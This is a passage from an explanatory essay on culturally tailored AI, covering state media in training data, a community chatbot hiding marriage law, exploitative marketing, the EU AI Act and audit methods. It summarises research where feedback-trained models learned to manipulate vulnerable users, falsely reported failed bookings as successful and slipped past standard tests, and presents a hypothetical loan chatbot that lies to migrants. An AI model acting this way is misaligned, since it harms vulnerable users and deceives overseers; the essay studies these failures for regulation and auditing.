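Government-controlled text may be one source of such differences. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced its influence in six studies, five of them about China. They looked for what they call state-coordinated media, meaning news articles that follow a Chinese government script or appear on an app for teaching official ideology.

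The researchers first searched CulturaX, a large open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents (1.64%) shared long passages with state-coordinated articles, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

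Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't reveal exactly what they train on, so Waight and colleagues checked whether the companies' models had memorised text from state-coordinated media. They took 20-word phrases typical of such media and gave the models the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

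To test whether this text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an older open model, on it. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar events had a weaker effect, and a random sample of other Chinese text also had some effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democracy.

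The next two studies tested commercial models by asking them the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each came from. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time when the question had nothing to do with China. In an example from the Associated Press' *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026), ChatGPT was asked whether China is a democracy. It said in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on how you define democracy. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party.

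The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. Countries with little press freedom also differ in many other ways, and Waight and colleagues accept that this result is only a correlation. They regard the Chinese studies as evidence of how it could arise.

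English is not a neutral standard either, and a difference between two answers doesn't show which is more accurate. But the pattern remained when the researchers compared against Chinese or Spanish instead. They also report that the main results held for the models that were newest when the paper came out.

All of this can happen without a government targeting chatbots. Waight and colleagues think the influence has been unintentional so far, though they expect governments to try it deliberately. Some may have begun. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting subjects on which a search finds few legitimate sources, so that chatbots pick up their version.

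Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher in Barcelona whom the Associated Press interviewed, recommends that developers avoid treating thousands of copies of one official story as independent voices. That would help with repetition, but it would not supply the articles that censors stopped people from writing.

These findings are a problem for anyone who wants to adapt a model to a culture by training it on local text. A model learns only from what people were able to publish, so its answers in a language may not express what the speakers think, even if they seem to. If a government minister closes a newspaper, a model will have far less of the editor's writing to learn from than the minister's, though both speak the language equally well.

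### Chatbots on Kosovo and Ukraine

Users may also get different political answers depending on their chatbot and location. In *When chatbots become 'answer engines'*, Mehmeti (2026) describes a comparison of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the Russian chatbot Alice that she led in 2025 for Hibrid.info and its parent organisation in Kosovo. Her team wrote 100 prompts about Kosovo's independence, the wars in the region and disputed territories elsewhere, such as Crimea and Cyprus. They entered each prompt in a new chat and checked the answers for accuracy.

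Most answers were broadly accurate. ChatGPT and DeepSeek did best, and their wording was often very similar, especially on Kosovo, even though the United States recognises Kosovo and China does not. The country where a developer is based is therefore an unreliable guide to how its chatbot will answer. Alice refused or evaded questions more often than the others and was less accurate on political subjects.

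The team also asked three of the questions in English from Kosovo, Albania, North Macedonia, Montenegro, Serbia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina. Answers from ChatGPT and DeepSeek stayed fairly stable. Alice replied in Russian in some countries, refused to answer in others and sometimes mixed languages in one answer. But chatbots' answers also vary from one attempt to the next, and three questions are too few to show that location caused the differences. Mehmeti adds that her team did not show that developers coordinated with political actors.

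Location would be a particularly bad cultural cue in this region, because many Serbs live in Kosovo and many Albanians live in Serbia and North Macedonia. A chatbot that gave everyone in a country its government's account would misjudge these minorities, and it would not show the majority that their neighbours dispute that account.

Language can have a similar effect. Euronews (2026) reports on a Policy Genome study that put seven questions based on Russian propaganda to six chatbots, including Claude, ChatGPT and Alice. How likely an answer was to contain disinformation depended partly on the language of the question. One question was whether the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha was staged. It was not, and the correct answer is the same for Russian speakers as for anyone else.

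### When a member disagrees with her community

Community leaders, like governments, can claim to speak for a culture. Suppose the elders of a small religious community commission a chatbot in the community's language. Hana, who is 19, asks it whether she can refuse the marriage her parents are planning. The chatbot explains how families in the community arrange marriages and suggests that she talk to her aunt. At the elders' request, the developer has kept it from mentioning that national law forbids anyone to marry her without her consent, or that a legal-aid office in the nearest town helps women who refuse.

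In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes two kinds of demand that a group can make. "External protections" shield the group from the decisions of the larger society, while "internal restrictions" stop its own members from questioning or changing its customs. He supports many external protections because they can make groups more equal, but he rejects internal restrictions that limit members' basic freedoms.

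By this standard, the elders could fairly ask a large AI company to support their language, correct its stereotypes about them and stop reproducing their sacred texts without permission. Hiding the marriage law is different, because it protects the community's customs only by keeping Hana from questioning them.

Some measures protect a community from outsiders but also restrict its own members. If the elders keep an old ceremony out of a model's training data, they protect it from outsiders, but they may also prevent young members from learning that people once performed it differently. A developer could reduce the conflict by giving only members access to the material, but it would then need a way to tell members from outsiders.

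Kymlicka wrote mainly about minorities within a state, but his distinction is also useful for small countries that depend on foreign AI companies. Estonians and Emiratis have good reason to complain if a chatbot gives them American family advice, like the advice Barkin's Indonesian friend received. Their complaint supports building a version for Emiratis that understands their customs, but not one that keeps criticism of the monarchy from them.

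Chandran Kukathas would be much slower to interfere with the elders. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argues that a free society should let people live together on terms that outsiders dislike, provided that members are free to leave. He distrusts governments that try to reform such communities, because reform gives officials a great deal of power over how people live. In his view, the state should not force the elders to change their chatbot, but the developer is also free to refuse to build it.

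His argument is harder to defend in Hana's case because the facts she lacks are about leaving. She is legally free to refuse the marriage and go, but she doesn't know that the law would protect her or that anybody would help. Kukathas accepts that a member may lose a great deal by leaving. Even so, elders who hide how to leave can hardly claim that members stay because they agree with the rules. The argument is also hard to apply to governments, since leaving a country can mean losing a home, a job and contact with one's family.

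In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), Susan Moller Okin asked who gets to say what a group wants. She pointed out that many of the customs groups seek to protect concern marriage, sex and children, and that the leaders who defend them are often older men. If the wider society defers to those leaders, women and girls may be worse off. Okin particularly wanted young women to take part in negotiations about group rights, because older women sometimes help enforce the customs.

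So neither the elders' approval nor the aunt's would show that the community approves of the chatbot. The developer would have to ask women of Hana's age in private. Some critics thought Okin judged minority cultures by their worst customs and overlooked what women value in them. That is a fair warning about Hana too, because she may want to stay and to marry a man her parents like, while knowing she is allowed to say no.

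In *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998), Uma Narayan argues that people tend to describe cultures as uniform and unchanging, and to mistake the values of powerful members for everybody's. The elders and their opponents can both make this mistake. Leaders also call only some changes a betrayal. Elders who have adopted mobile phones and ordered a chatbot may still dismiss Hana's question as a foreign idea. But a woman who argues with her community's customs is taking part in its culture, as people in every culture do.

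If the chatbot followed Narayan's advice, it could tell Hana that many families expect to make the choice and that some women have refused, and explain what the law allows. It would not tell her that women in her culture accept their family's choice or, just as crudely, that her culture oppresses women.

UNESCO's Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity (2001) limits all such claims. It compares the value of cultural diversity for humanity to that of biodiversity for nature, and it defends the rights of minorities and indigenous peoples. But Article 4 forbids using cultural diversity to justify violating human rights or limiting their scope. International human rights law requires free consent to marriage and protects the right to seek information, so the elders can't defend the omissions as part of their culture.

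The declaration is not a binding treaty, however, and it relies on other agreements to define the rights. The main treaty on free expression, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, lets states restrict speech for certain purposes, including public order and morals, which governments can interpret very broadly. Some governments have also not fully accepted it. China, for instance, has signed but not ratified it. Governments have less room for interpretation on laws against criticising the authorities. The Oversight Board notes that the UN committee that interprets the treaty considers such laws incompatible with it.

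### What may a state decide?

States still have a good claim to some authority over how chatbots behave. If nobody in Estonia decides how a chatbot should treat Estonian customs, a company in California will, and Estonians can't vote to replace it. An elected parliament has to debate its rules in public and can change them after complaints. Courts can check whether officials apply them fairly.

Countries also have good reasons to make different laws. Germany bans Holocaust denial and the United States does not, largely because of their different histories. Many countries forbid publishing the names of children in criminal cases. A chatbot that follows such laws where they apply, and tells users that it does, isn't manipulating anybody.

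State influence on a model's answers can be helpful. Waight and colleagues also looked at vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries and found strong signs that public health information influences models in a similar way to state media. A parent who asks in Estonian when to vaccinate her baby probably wants the Estonian schedule.

A parliament can decide what a service may publish, but it can't change what happened. If a law forbids a chatbot to describe a protest, the chatbot can obey by saying that it may not discuss the subject. A claim that nobody protested would still be false. A democratic government can also treat minorities badly, so winning an election doesn't entitle it to speak for them about their customs.

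A state has even less authority to speak for a culture when the people affected have no say in its decisions. People in the Emirates can't vote out their rulers, and nearly nine in ten residents are foreign citizens. OpenAI may still have to obey Emirati law to operate there. If the law prevents its chatbot from answering a question, the chatbot should say, "Emirati law does not allow me to answer this." Saying "In our culture, we don't discuss this" would attribute the rulers' decision to millions of people who had no part in it.

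Governments that promise to protect neutrality also need scrutiny. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission sought comments in July 2026 on a proposed policy about AI companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. The policy's aim resembles that of OpenAI's rule about the balance of facts. But an agency that enforces the policy must decide which answers are distorted, and a government could use that power against answers it dislikes.

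A country's restrictions should also apply only within its borders. Social media companies can hide a post in the country where it is illegal and leave it visible elsewhere. But a restriction trained into a model applies wherever the model is used, so a Thai law could affect a student in Brisbane. A company that must comply with such a law should therefore use a separate rule for that country, which it can record, publish and later remove. The Oversight Board recommends that companies disclose government requests and tell users which country's restriction affected an answer.

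Users also need somewhere else to ask. If the global version of ChatGPT remains available in the Emirates, people there can compare its answers with those of the government's version, and Albergotti points out that some open models are becoming small enough to run on a phone. Hana could ask a general-purpose chatbot in the national language, but she will do this only if she suspects that the elders' chatbot has left something out. Its friendly advice to talk to her aunt gives her no reason to suspect this. Even a refusal to discuss marriage law would help her more, if it referred her to a lawyer, because she would then know that there was a law to ask about.

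## When does tailoring exploit a community, and what does the law forbid?

The elders behind Hana's chatbot used her culture to keep her in the community. Sellers can also use a culture to take money from its members, without lying about who they are. Two American examples from before chatbots are the marketing of menthol cigarettes to Black Americans and affinity fraud, a type of investment scam.

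### Menthol cigarettes

In a 1953 survey, 5% of Black Americans preferred Kool, a menthol cigarette brand, compared with 2% of White Americans. Kool's maker, Brown & Williamson, then began aiming the brand at Black Americans, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American pressure group. By 2019, about 85% of Black adults who smoked cigarettes used menthol ones, according to the CDC's *Unfair and Unjust Practices and Conditions Harm African American People*. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the 1953 survey figures cover only Kool, and they can't show how much of the later preference came from marketing.

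The CDC describes tobacco advertisements from the 1970s and 1980s with messages tailored to Black people and pictures of Black models or hip-hop icons. Tobacco companies donated to historically Black colleges and to influential Black people, and they advertised more heavily in magazines with many Black readers. One campaign put on hip-hop concerts in convenience stores. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Marketing Menthol* (2026) traces the targeting to the 1950s and says it included sponsorship of community and music events.

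Health educators use many of the same methods, as they did at the Hawaiian cancer-screening day. But the screening could save the lives of the people who came, whereas cigarettes damage nearly every organ. Menthol hides the harsh taste of tobacco, makes the smoke easier to inhale and can make quitting harder. The CDC cites a 2011 modeling estimate that a national ban on menthol cigarettes could save more than 600,000 lives by 2050, including those of nearly 250,000 Black people. The exact numbers depend on guesses about what smokers would do after a ban, but there is little doubt that the marketing benefited tobacco companies and harmed Black smokers.

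The American Heart Association's *How the Tobacco Industry Targets Black American Communities* (2025) also claims that the industry knows racism causes stress, knows stress can lead people to smoke, and deliberately takes advantage of this. The CDC supports part of the claim, reporting that the pressure of discrimination has been associated with starting to use tobacco and can make quitting harder. But it doesn't claim that companies designed their advertisements around that stress, and a charity's fact sheet is weak evidence of a company's motives.

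Some of the menthol marketing reached children, so adults' ability to choose is a poor defence of the marketing as a whole. In neighbourhoods with more Black children, shops were more likely to advertise menthol near the sweets, and about 58% of Black smokers aged 12 to 17 used menthol cigarettes in 2019. Addiction also makes it harder for adults to act on a change of mind. A defender of the companies could still fairly tell anyone who thinks Black customers are unusually gullible that Black adults can choose a cigarette as well as anyone else, and that it is insulting to assume an advertisement overpowers them.

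### Affinity fraud

Affinity fraud is an investment scam aimed at an identifiable group, often a religious or ethnic community. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's guide *Stopping Affinity Fraud in Your Community* (2023), its promoters often belong to the group or pretend to. Pretenders resemble the false AI personas discussed earlier. A real member, however, can tell the truth about his church, family and home town while lying only about the investment.

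The SEC's *Investor Alert* (2014) explains that these frauds almost always involve a fake investment or lies about important details, such as the risk of loss. Many are Ponzi schemes, in which the promoter pays earlier investors with money from newer ones to make the investment look successful. In one case, the SEC alleged that the organisers of a Ponzi scheme had raised over $16 million from more than 190 investors, many of them elderly Jehovah's Witnesses. Financial Advisor's *SEC Issues Investor Alert on Affinity Scams* reports a 2012 case in which the agency accused a man of running an $11 million Ponzi scheme that mainly targeted African American churchgoers.

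The victims' trust was reasonable. The SEC's *Investor Alert* about sellers who have something in common with their customers notes that people may find it hard to believe a man from their church would cheat them, and that they are usually right. The fraudster exploits a habit of trust that otherwise serves the community well. He may also recruit its leaders, who often believe in the investment and lose their own money. Because their recommendation is sincere, members can't detect the scheme by judging whether their pastor is lying.

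Loyalty also protects the fraudster afterwards. Victims may not report the fraud because they don't want to embarrass themselves or their group, especially if a leader is involved. Similarly, if a chatbot speaks a community's language and a local leader has recommended it, a user who loses money may be reluctant to blame the chatbot or the leader in front of outsiders.

### Whose interest, and through what weakness?

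These examples suggest asking whose interest tailoring serves and whether it exploits a weakness, such as isolation, insecure legal status or fear of shame.

Profit alone is weak evidence of exploitation, since Bikash's festival reminder could make money for the app and still be useful to him. A seller's interests conflict with a customer's when the seller gains mainly from what the customer loses, as with a Ponzi scheme or a loan that the borrower can't repay.

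A weakness here means a circumstance that makes it harder for someone to examine an offer, refuse it or complain about it later. An isolated person has nobody to ask for a second opinion. Someone without a secure residence permit may avoid officials who could help her. People can accept a bad bargain out of shame and then keep quiet about it for the same reason. These weaknesses do not imply that someone is less intelligent, and most members of a minority may not have them.

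Tailoring can take account of a person's weakness without exploiting it. A legal-aid chatbot that knows a woman fears deportation can explain that its lawyers won't report her, which reduces the effect of her fear. A lender that mentions deportation to hurry her into signing depends on that fear. If an appeal would lose most of its force once she had a secure permit or a friend to consult, it probably relied on her weakness.

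A company that lends to migrants whom banks refuse offers them something useful, and it may reasonably charge more if it expects more of them to default. But if it charges three times what would cover that risk because it knows they can't borrow anywhere else, it is exploiting them, even if everything in its advertisements is true. An outsider would need to see the company's costs to tell fair pricing from exploitation, since its conversations with borrowers might look the same in both cases.

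The two questions can also have different answers. A clinic's chatbot that shames a man into getting vaccinated serves his interest but still does process harm. Tailoring is exploitation in the full sense only when it does process harm and also fails to serve the person's interest.

### How a model can learn to exploit people

A language model can learn to single out vulnerable users without anyone asking it to, whereas cigarette companies had to commission surveys to find a profitable group.

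Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. Other language models played the users and gave Llama's replies the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained Llama to produce more replies like those that had earned approval, and repeated the process over several rounds.

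In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users approved of sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers call gameable, approved when the model encouraged their plans. The model was not told which users were gameable, but it received a short background on each user, which made the gameable ones sound gullible or dependent on the therapist. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else suitable advice.

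An example with invented figures shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose sound advice gets a thumbs up from 70% of ordinary users and 20% of gameable users, while harmful encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of gameable users.

| What the model does | Calculation | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 | 11.6% |
| Advises everyone soundly | 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.20 | 69.0% |
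| Encourages only gameable users | 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.90 | 70.4% |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the model's ratings, so training discourages it. Targeting raises approval by only 1.4 percentage points, but no available strategy scores higher. A manager checking the overall figure would see a slight improvement and have no reason to investigate.

The model also learned to report that bookings had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. Williams and colleagues tried to stop this by using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false reports stopped, but the model began to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

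Adding ordinary safety data to the training didn't help much either, even when it made up 75% of the total. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also didn't reveal the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained therapist model scored about the same on these tests as the original model, presumably because the tests didn't include the kind of user it had learned to target.

When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it doesn't prove an intention to manipulate. But it suggests that a company shouldn't be reassured by a chatbot that explains every sale as good for the customer.

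The researchers simulated the users in this experiment and decided in advance that some would reward harmful replies. The results therefore show what training on approval can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. The models were also small by today's standards, although Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly.

Later evidence from real users concerns flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it made the model too agreeable. The company explained the following month that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had together weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. It had not tested for sycophancy before release. This fits with what Williams and colleagues found about feedback and testing, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT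 targeted vulnerable people.

Nobody in these cases tested cultural cues, but they could matter. Williams and colleagues found that the model still learned to target gameable users when their backgrounds did not describe them as gullible, as long as something distinguished them from other users. If recent migrants were more likely than other customers to accept a bad loan, a model rewarded for each loan could learn to treat their dialect as a sign of an easy sale. Removing nationality from the customer records would not prevent this.

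### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation and exploitation since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its interpretation in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

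Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation and deception. Four conditions have to hold at the same time.

- Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal techniques, which people don't consciously notice, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
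- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

The word "purposefully" is misleading, because the Commission doesn't think anyone has to intend the manipulation. A system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn better human feedback, as happened in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. A company therefore can't defend itself just by showing that nobody wrote the manipulative text. However, the ban does not cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate measures against likely significant harm.

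The influence also doesn't have to be hidden, because the Commission includes techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. On this point the law is closer to Noggle's and Barnhill's views than to the definition of manipulation as hidden influence.

To decide whether a system impairs people's decisions, authorities should consider the average member of the group it targets. The Commission borrows this idea from EU consumer law, in which the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, "considering social, cultural and linguistic factors". So a lender that advertises in Bengali to newly arrived workers can't assume they know what a native customer would know about local credit. If a system tailors its manipulation so closely that considering an average member isn't useful, authorities may instead examine its effect on particular people.

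Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Act's preamble gives living in extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority as examples of such a social or economic situation. The Commission adds that temporary circumstances may count, including migration status, unemployment and heavy debt. Loneliness does not count, because anyone may experience it, but a system that exploits it may still break the ban on manipulation.

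The minority example covers only people whose susceptibility results from belonging to the group, not every member of a minority. A well-paid surgeon from a religious minority who has plenty of advisers may have no vulnerability for a loan advertisement to exploit, while a new arrival who worships at the same temple may have several.

The Commission gives the example of a personalised chatbot that has some migrants among its users. The chatbot identifies their discontent and insecure position and exploits both to push them towards extremism, including violence. It was not designed specifically for migrants, so a general-purpose service can break this ban as well as one made for a single community.

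The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Persuasion respects people's freedom to choose, gives them relevant and accurate information, and is open about the system's purpose. In the Commission's example, a system that reads customers' emotions is persuasive if they know about it and it uses the information to support them, but manipulative if it reads them secretly and offers higher prices when they are most likely to buy. By the same reasoning, an app may mention a festival openly, but shouldn't secretly raise its fees when it detects that a customer is anxious to send money home in time.

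Many advertisements don't meet this ideal of persuasion, since few explain their purpose or benefit both sides equally. But the Act's preamble states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Much influence therefore falls short of the ideal without being illegal under Article 5.

### A loan chatbot for migrants

Suppose a lender in an EU country offers a chatbot in Bengali and advertises it to Bangladeshi workers who have searched online for help with residence permits. The lender trained the model by rewarding it for every signed loan. Rafiq, who earns €950 a month and is waiting for his permit, asks the chatbot how much it costs to send money home. It offers him a loan of €2,000, to be repaid at €260 a month for a year.

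When Rafiq hesitates, the chatbot falsely tells him that a loan will show the immigration office he is settled. It adds that his cousins in Sylhet must be wondering why he has nothing to send after a year in Europe. No employee wrote or approved these remarks. The total repayment, €3,120, appears only in a contract that he can't read. He signs, misses his fifth payment and takes out a second loan to cover it.

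The lender easily meets the condition about use because it runs the chatbot for customers in the EU. It is therefore responsible as the deployer, and also as the provider if it developed the system. If the lender bought the chatbot from a software company, that company has its own duties as the provider.

The chatbot also uses prohibited techniques. Its claim about the immigration office is deceptive, and the remark about the cousins puts pressure on Rafiq without telling him anything about the loan. The lender would struggle to defend this behaviour as unintended or incidental, because it rewarded signed loans, aimed its advertisements at people worried about their permits and apparently didn't check what the chatbot told them.

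The authority would next have to consider whether the techniques materially distort decisions. The average person in the targeted group is a Bangladeshi worker without a secure permit who can't read the contract. He would struggle to discover that the claim about immigration is false, or to work out the total cost without multiplying the payments himself. The lender's records could help show whether he would have refused without the pressure. If, in otherwise similar conversations, 12 in 100 customers sign when the chatbot mentions permits and 5 in 100 when it doesn't, the claim probably makes a difference. The authority need not prove this for Rafiq in particular, because a likely effect is enough.

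That leaves significant harm, which the Act doesn't define. The Commission suggests considering how severe and lasting the harm is, how it combines with other harms, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The harm to Rafiq is probably significant, because Rafiq pays €1,120 for the loan, more than a month's wages, and now has a second debt.

Both bans could apply, but the Commission recommends choosing between them by the dominant aspect of the case. The lender looked for people with permit problems and its chatbot used those problems to sell loans, so Article 5(1)(b) fits better. In a similar example from the Commission, an algorithm targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products.

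Changing a few details can change the result.

| Version of the chatbot | Likely result under Article 5 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| As described | Prohibited | It exploits insecure status and causes serious debt |
| Speaks Bengali, states the total cost and doesn't mention permits or relatives | Allowed | It gives accurate information and exploits nothing |
| Uses the same pressure to sell a loan that costs €15 | Probably outside the ban | The harm is too small |
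| Makes the false claim very rarely, although the lender tested for it and trained the model against it | Probably outside the ban on manipulation | The behaviour is incidental and the lender took precautions |

A lender may also use a customer's situation lawfully. The Commission accepts AI banking services that take account of a person's economic position if they comply with EU law and are designed to protect and support vulnerable customers. For example, a chatbot could use the fact that Rafiq is waiting for his permit to warn him against signing a loan he would still be repaying after his job ends.

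Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* explains that since 2 August 2026, AI systems that talk to people must also tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That notice would not have corrected Rafiq's false belief about the immigration office.

### What the law leaves out

An influence can be wrong without being illegal. The Commission's clearest example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer users towards healthier habits, such as quitting smoking. Users may suffer some discomfort, but their health improves in the long run. The Commission concludes that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, so the ban doesn't apply.

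Suppose the chatbot serves a migrant community and has learned that its users dread disgracing their parents. Without telling them, it works small reminders of disgrace into conversations about other subjects until they give up cigarettes. They may be glad to have stopped, but nobody asked whether they wanted treatment that works on their shame, and many smokers who want to quit would agree to an honest programme. The chatbot causes process harm even though the outcome is good. The Commission comes close to admitting this elsewhere, when it describes subliminal language teaching as acceptable because students know about it and freely consent.

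The ban can also fail to cover small losses. The Commission treats the number of victims as relevant, but it also requires the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. If a chatbot manipulated 100,000 migrants into paying an unnecessary €8 fee, the fees would total €800,000, but none of them would suffer much harm.

The threshold is high for good reasons. Companies that break these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. If the law applied such penalties to every calculated greeting, companies would be afraid to adapt anything, and Bengali speakers might get no chatbot.

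Other laws cover some of what the ban misses. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm, so it could cover the €8 fee. Data protection law may restrict what a company does with information about someone's religion or origin. But consumer law applies to businesses dealing with consumers, and a free chatbot from a public health agency may not count as a commercial practice. The agency would have to hold itself to a higher standard than the ban requires.

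If poor training data accidentally cause a chatbot to give migrants worse advice, the Commission does not automatically consider that exploitation, because the system isn't targeting them. That changes if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them, is aware of the significant harm this is likely to cause, and does nothing to correct it. This could tempt companies not to check for bias. Laws against discrimination still apply, but victims can rarely see what advice other customers received.

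### Amendments and enforcement

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The changes postponed many duties for high-risk systems and added two bans to Article 5, according to *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) by the Irish law firm William Fry. The new bans cover AI systems that create intimate images without consent and those that create child sexual abuse material. The firm mentions no change to the bans on manipulation and exploitation.

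The new bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, include a test that would suit cases where a system learns to exploit people. A provider can break the bans without designing a system for the forbidden purpose if the forbidden output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An investigator could apply a similar test to a loan chatbot by having many simulated customers mention a permit problem and counting how often the chatbot uses it against them. Article 5(1)(a) and (b) do not explicitly include such a test.

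Enforcement has barely begun. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, asking providers of general-purpose models about safety, security, copyright and training data. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that, on the day the new bans took effect, the Commission also questioned Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create fake nude images, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act. None of these steps concerned cultural manipulation, so it is still unclear how strictly authorities and courts will interpret the conditions.

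National authorities would normally handle a case like Rafiq's. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to them, and they can also investigate on their own initiative. Rafiq himself may be unwilling to complain. He may fear that any contact with officials will affect his permit, and he may be ashamed of his debt. The SEC describes similar reluctance among victims of affinity fraud. A migrants' association or a consumer group could collect several customers' conversations and complain, so that no customer has to come forward alone.

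China regulates a narrower group of services. Its rules on human-like AI interaction took effect on 15 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. It proposed banning them from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions, with no threshold of significant harm. The draft also called for training data that reflect socialist values and traditional Chinese culture, combining protection for users with state control over what counts as their culture. A rule of this kind would cover Rafiq's chatbot if it chatted to him like an elder brother from Sylhet, but perhaps not if it answered as a plain loan assistant and put the same pressure on him.

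## How can a deployed system be tested?

A consumer group that complains about Rafiq's loan chatbot needs evidence of how it treats customers like him, and so does a provider that wants to find such a problem before anyone complains. The six steps below would produce that evidence. The example is Bikash's money-transfer assistant, and the auditor works for its provider, so she can see how the assistant operates.

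### Step 1: Record the adaptations and who profits

Before questioning the assistant, the auditor lists every way it treats Nepali customers differently. She asks the provider who chose each difference and why.

| Adaptation | Who chose it | Goal | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in Nepali | Product team | Customers understand the fees | Customers and provider |
| Reminder before Dashain | Marketing team | Money arrives in time | Customers and provider |
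| Loan offer before Dashain | Lender and provider | Sell loans | Lender, through interest; provider, through commission |
| Remarks about a son's duty | Nobody; the model learned them in training | None | Lender and provider |

The auditor also records the model version, the cues the model receives and what the company rewarded during training, because those rewards may explain remarks that nobody deliberately chose.

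Knowing who profits helps her decide where to look. The lender gains if customers don't hear about the penalty for a missed payment, but nobody gains if they don't hear about a branch's opening hours. She works with debt advisers who know Nepali workers to list the facts that any answer about the loan should contain, such as the total repayment, the penalty and the commission. They make the list before she reads any answers, so that she can't adjust it to suit the results.

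### Step 2: Change only the cultural cue

In a paired-prompt test, the auditor asks the same question with only the cultural cue changed and compares the answers. She might ask whether to take the 3,000-riyal loan, with and without the sentence "I'm from Nepal". She asks each question in a new conversation with no stored memories. She also tries an irrelevant sentence, such as "I'm writing on my phone", because any extra sentence can alter a model's answer.

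Suppose she collects 400 independent answers without the cue and 400 with it. The assistant leaves out the penalty for missed payments in 24 of the answers without the cue (6%) and 60 of the answers with it (15%). These numbers are invented, but the calculation is standard.

- Difference: 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points
- Standard error: √(0.06 × 0.94 / 400 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.0214
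- 95% confidence interval: 0.09 ± 1.96 × 0.0214, or about 4.8 to 13.2 points

Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. If 10,000 customers mentioned that they were Nepali, about 900 more of them (interval 480 to 1,320) would miss the warning than if they had not mentioned it.

The interval is valid only if the answers are independent. If the auditor had asked 40 questions ten times each, four badly handled questions could have produced all 36 extra omissions. The cue would then make a large difference to those four questions and no difference to the rest, so the average of 9 points would not describe any of the 40. She should look at the results for each question and repeat the test with new questions.

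The test shows that mentioning Nepal makes this version of the assistant more likely to leave out a material fact, but not that the assistant is manipulating anyone. The model may have learned a stereotype that Nepali customers want short answers, or it may tend to give answers that please them. The test also can't show whether customers learn about the penalty elsewhere, or whether more of them borrow as a result of the omission.

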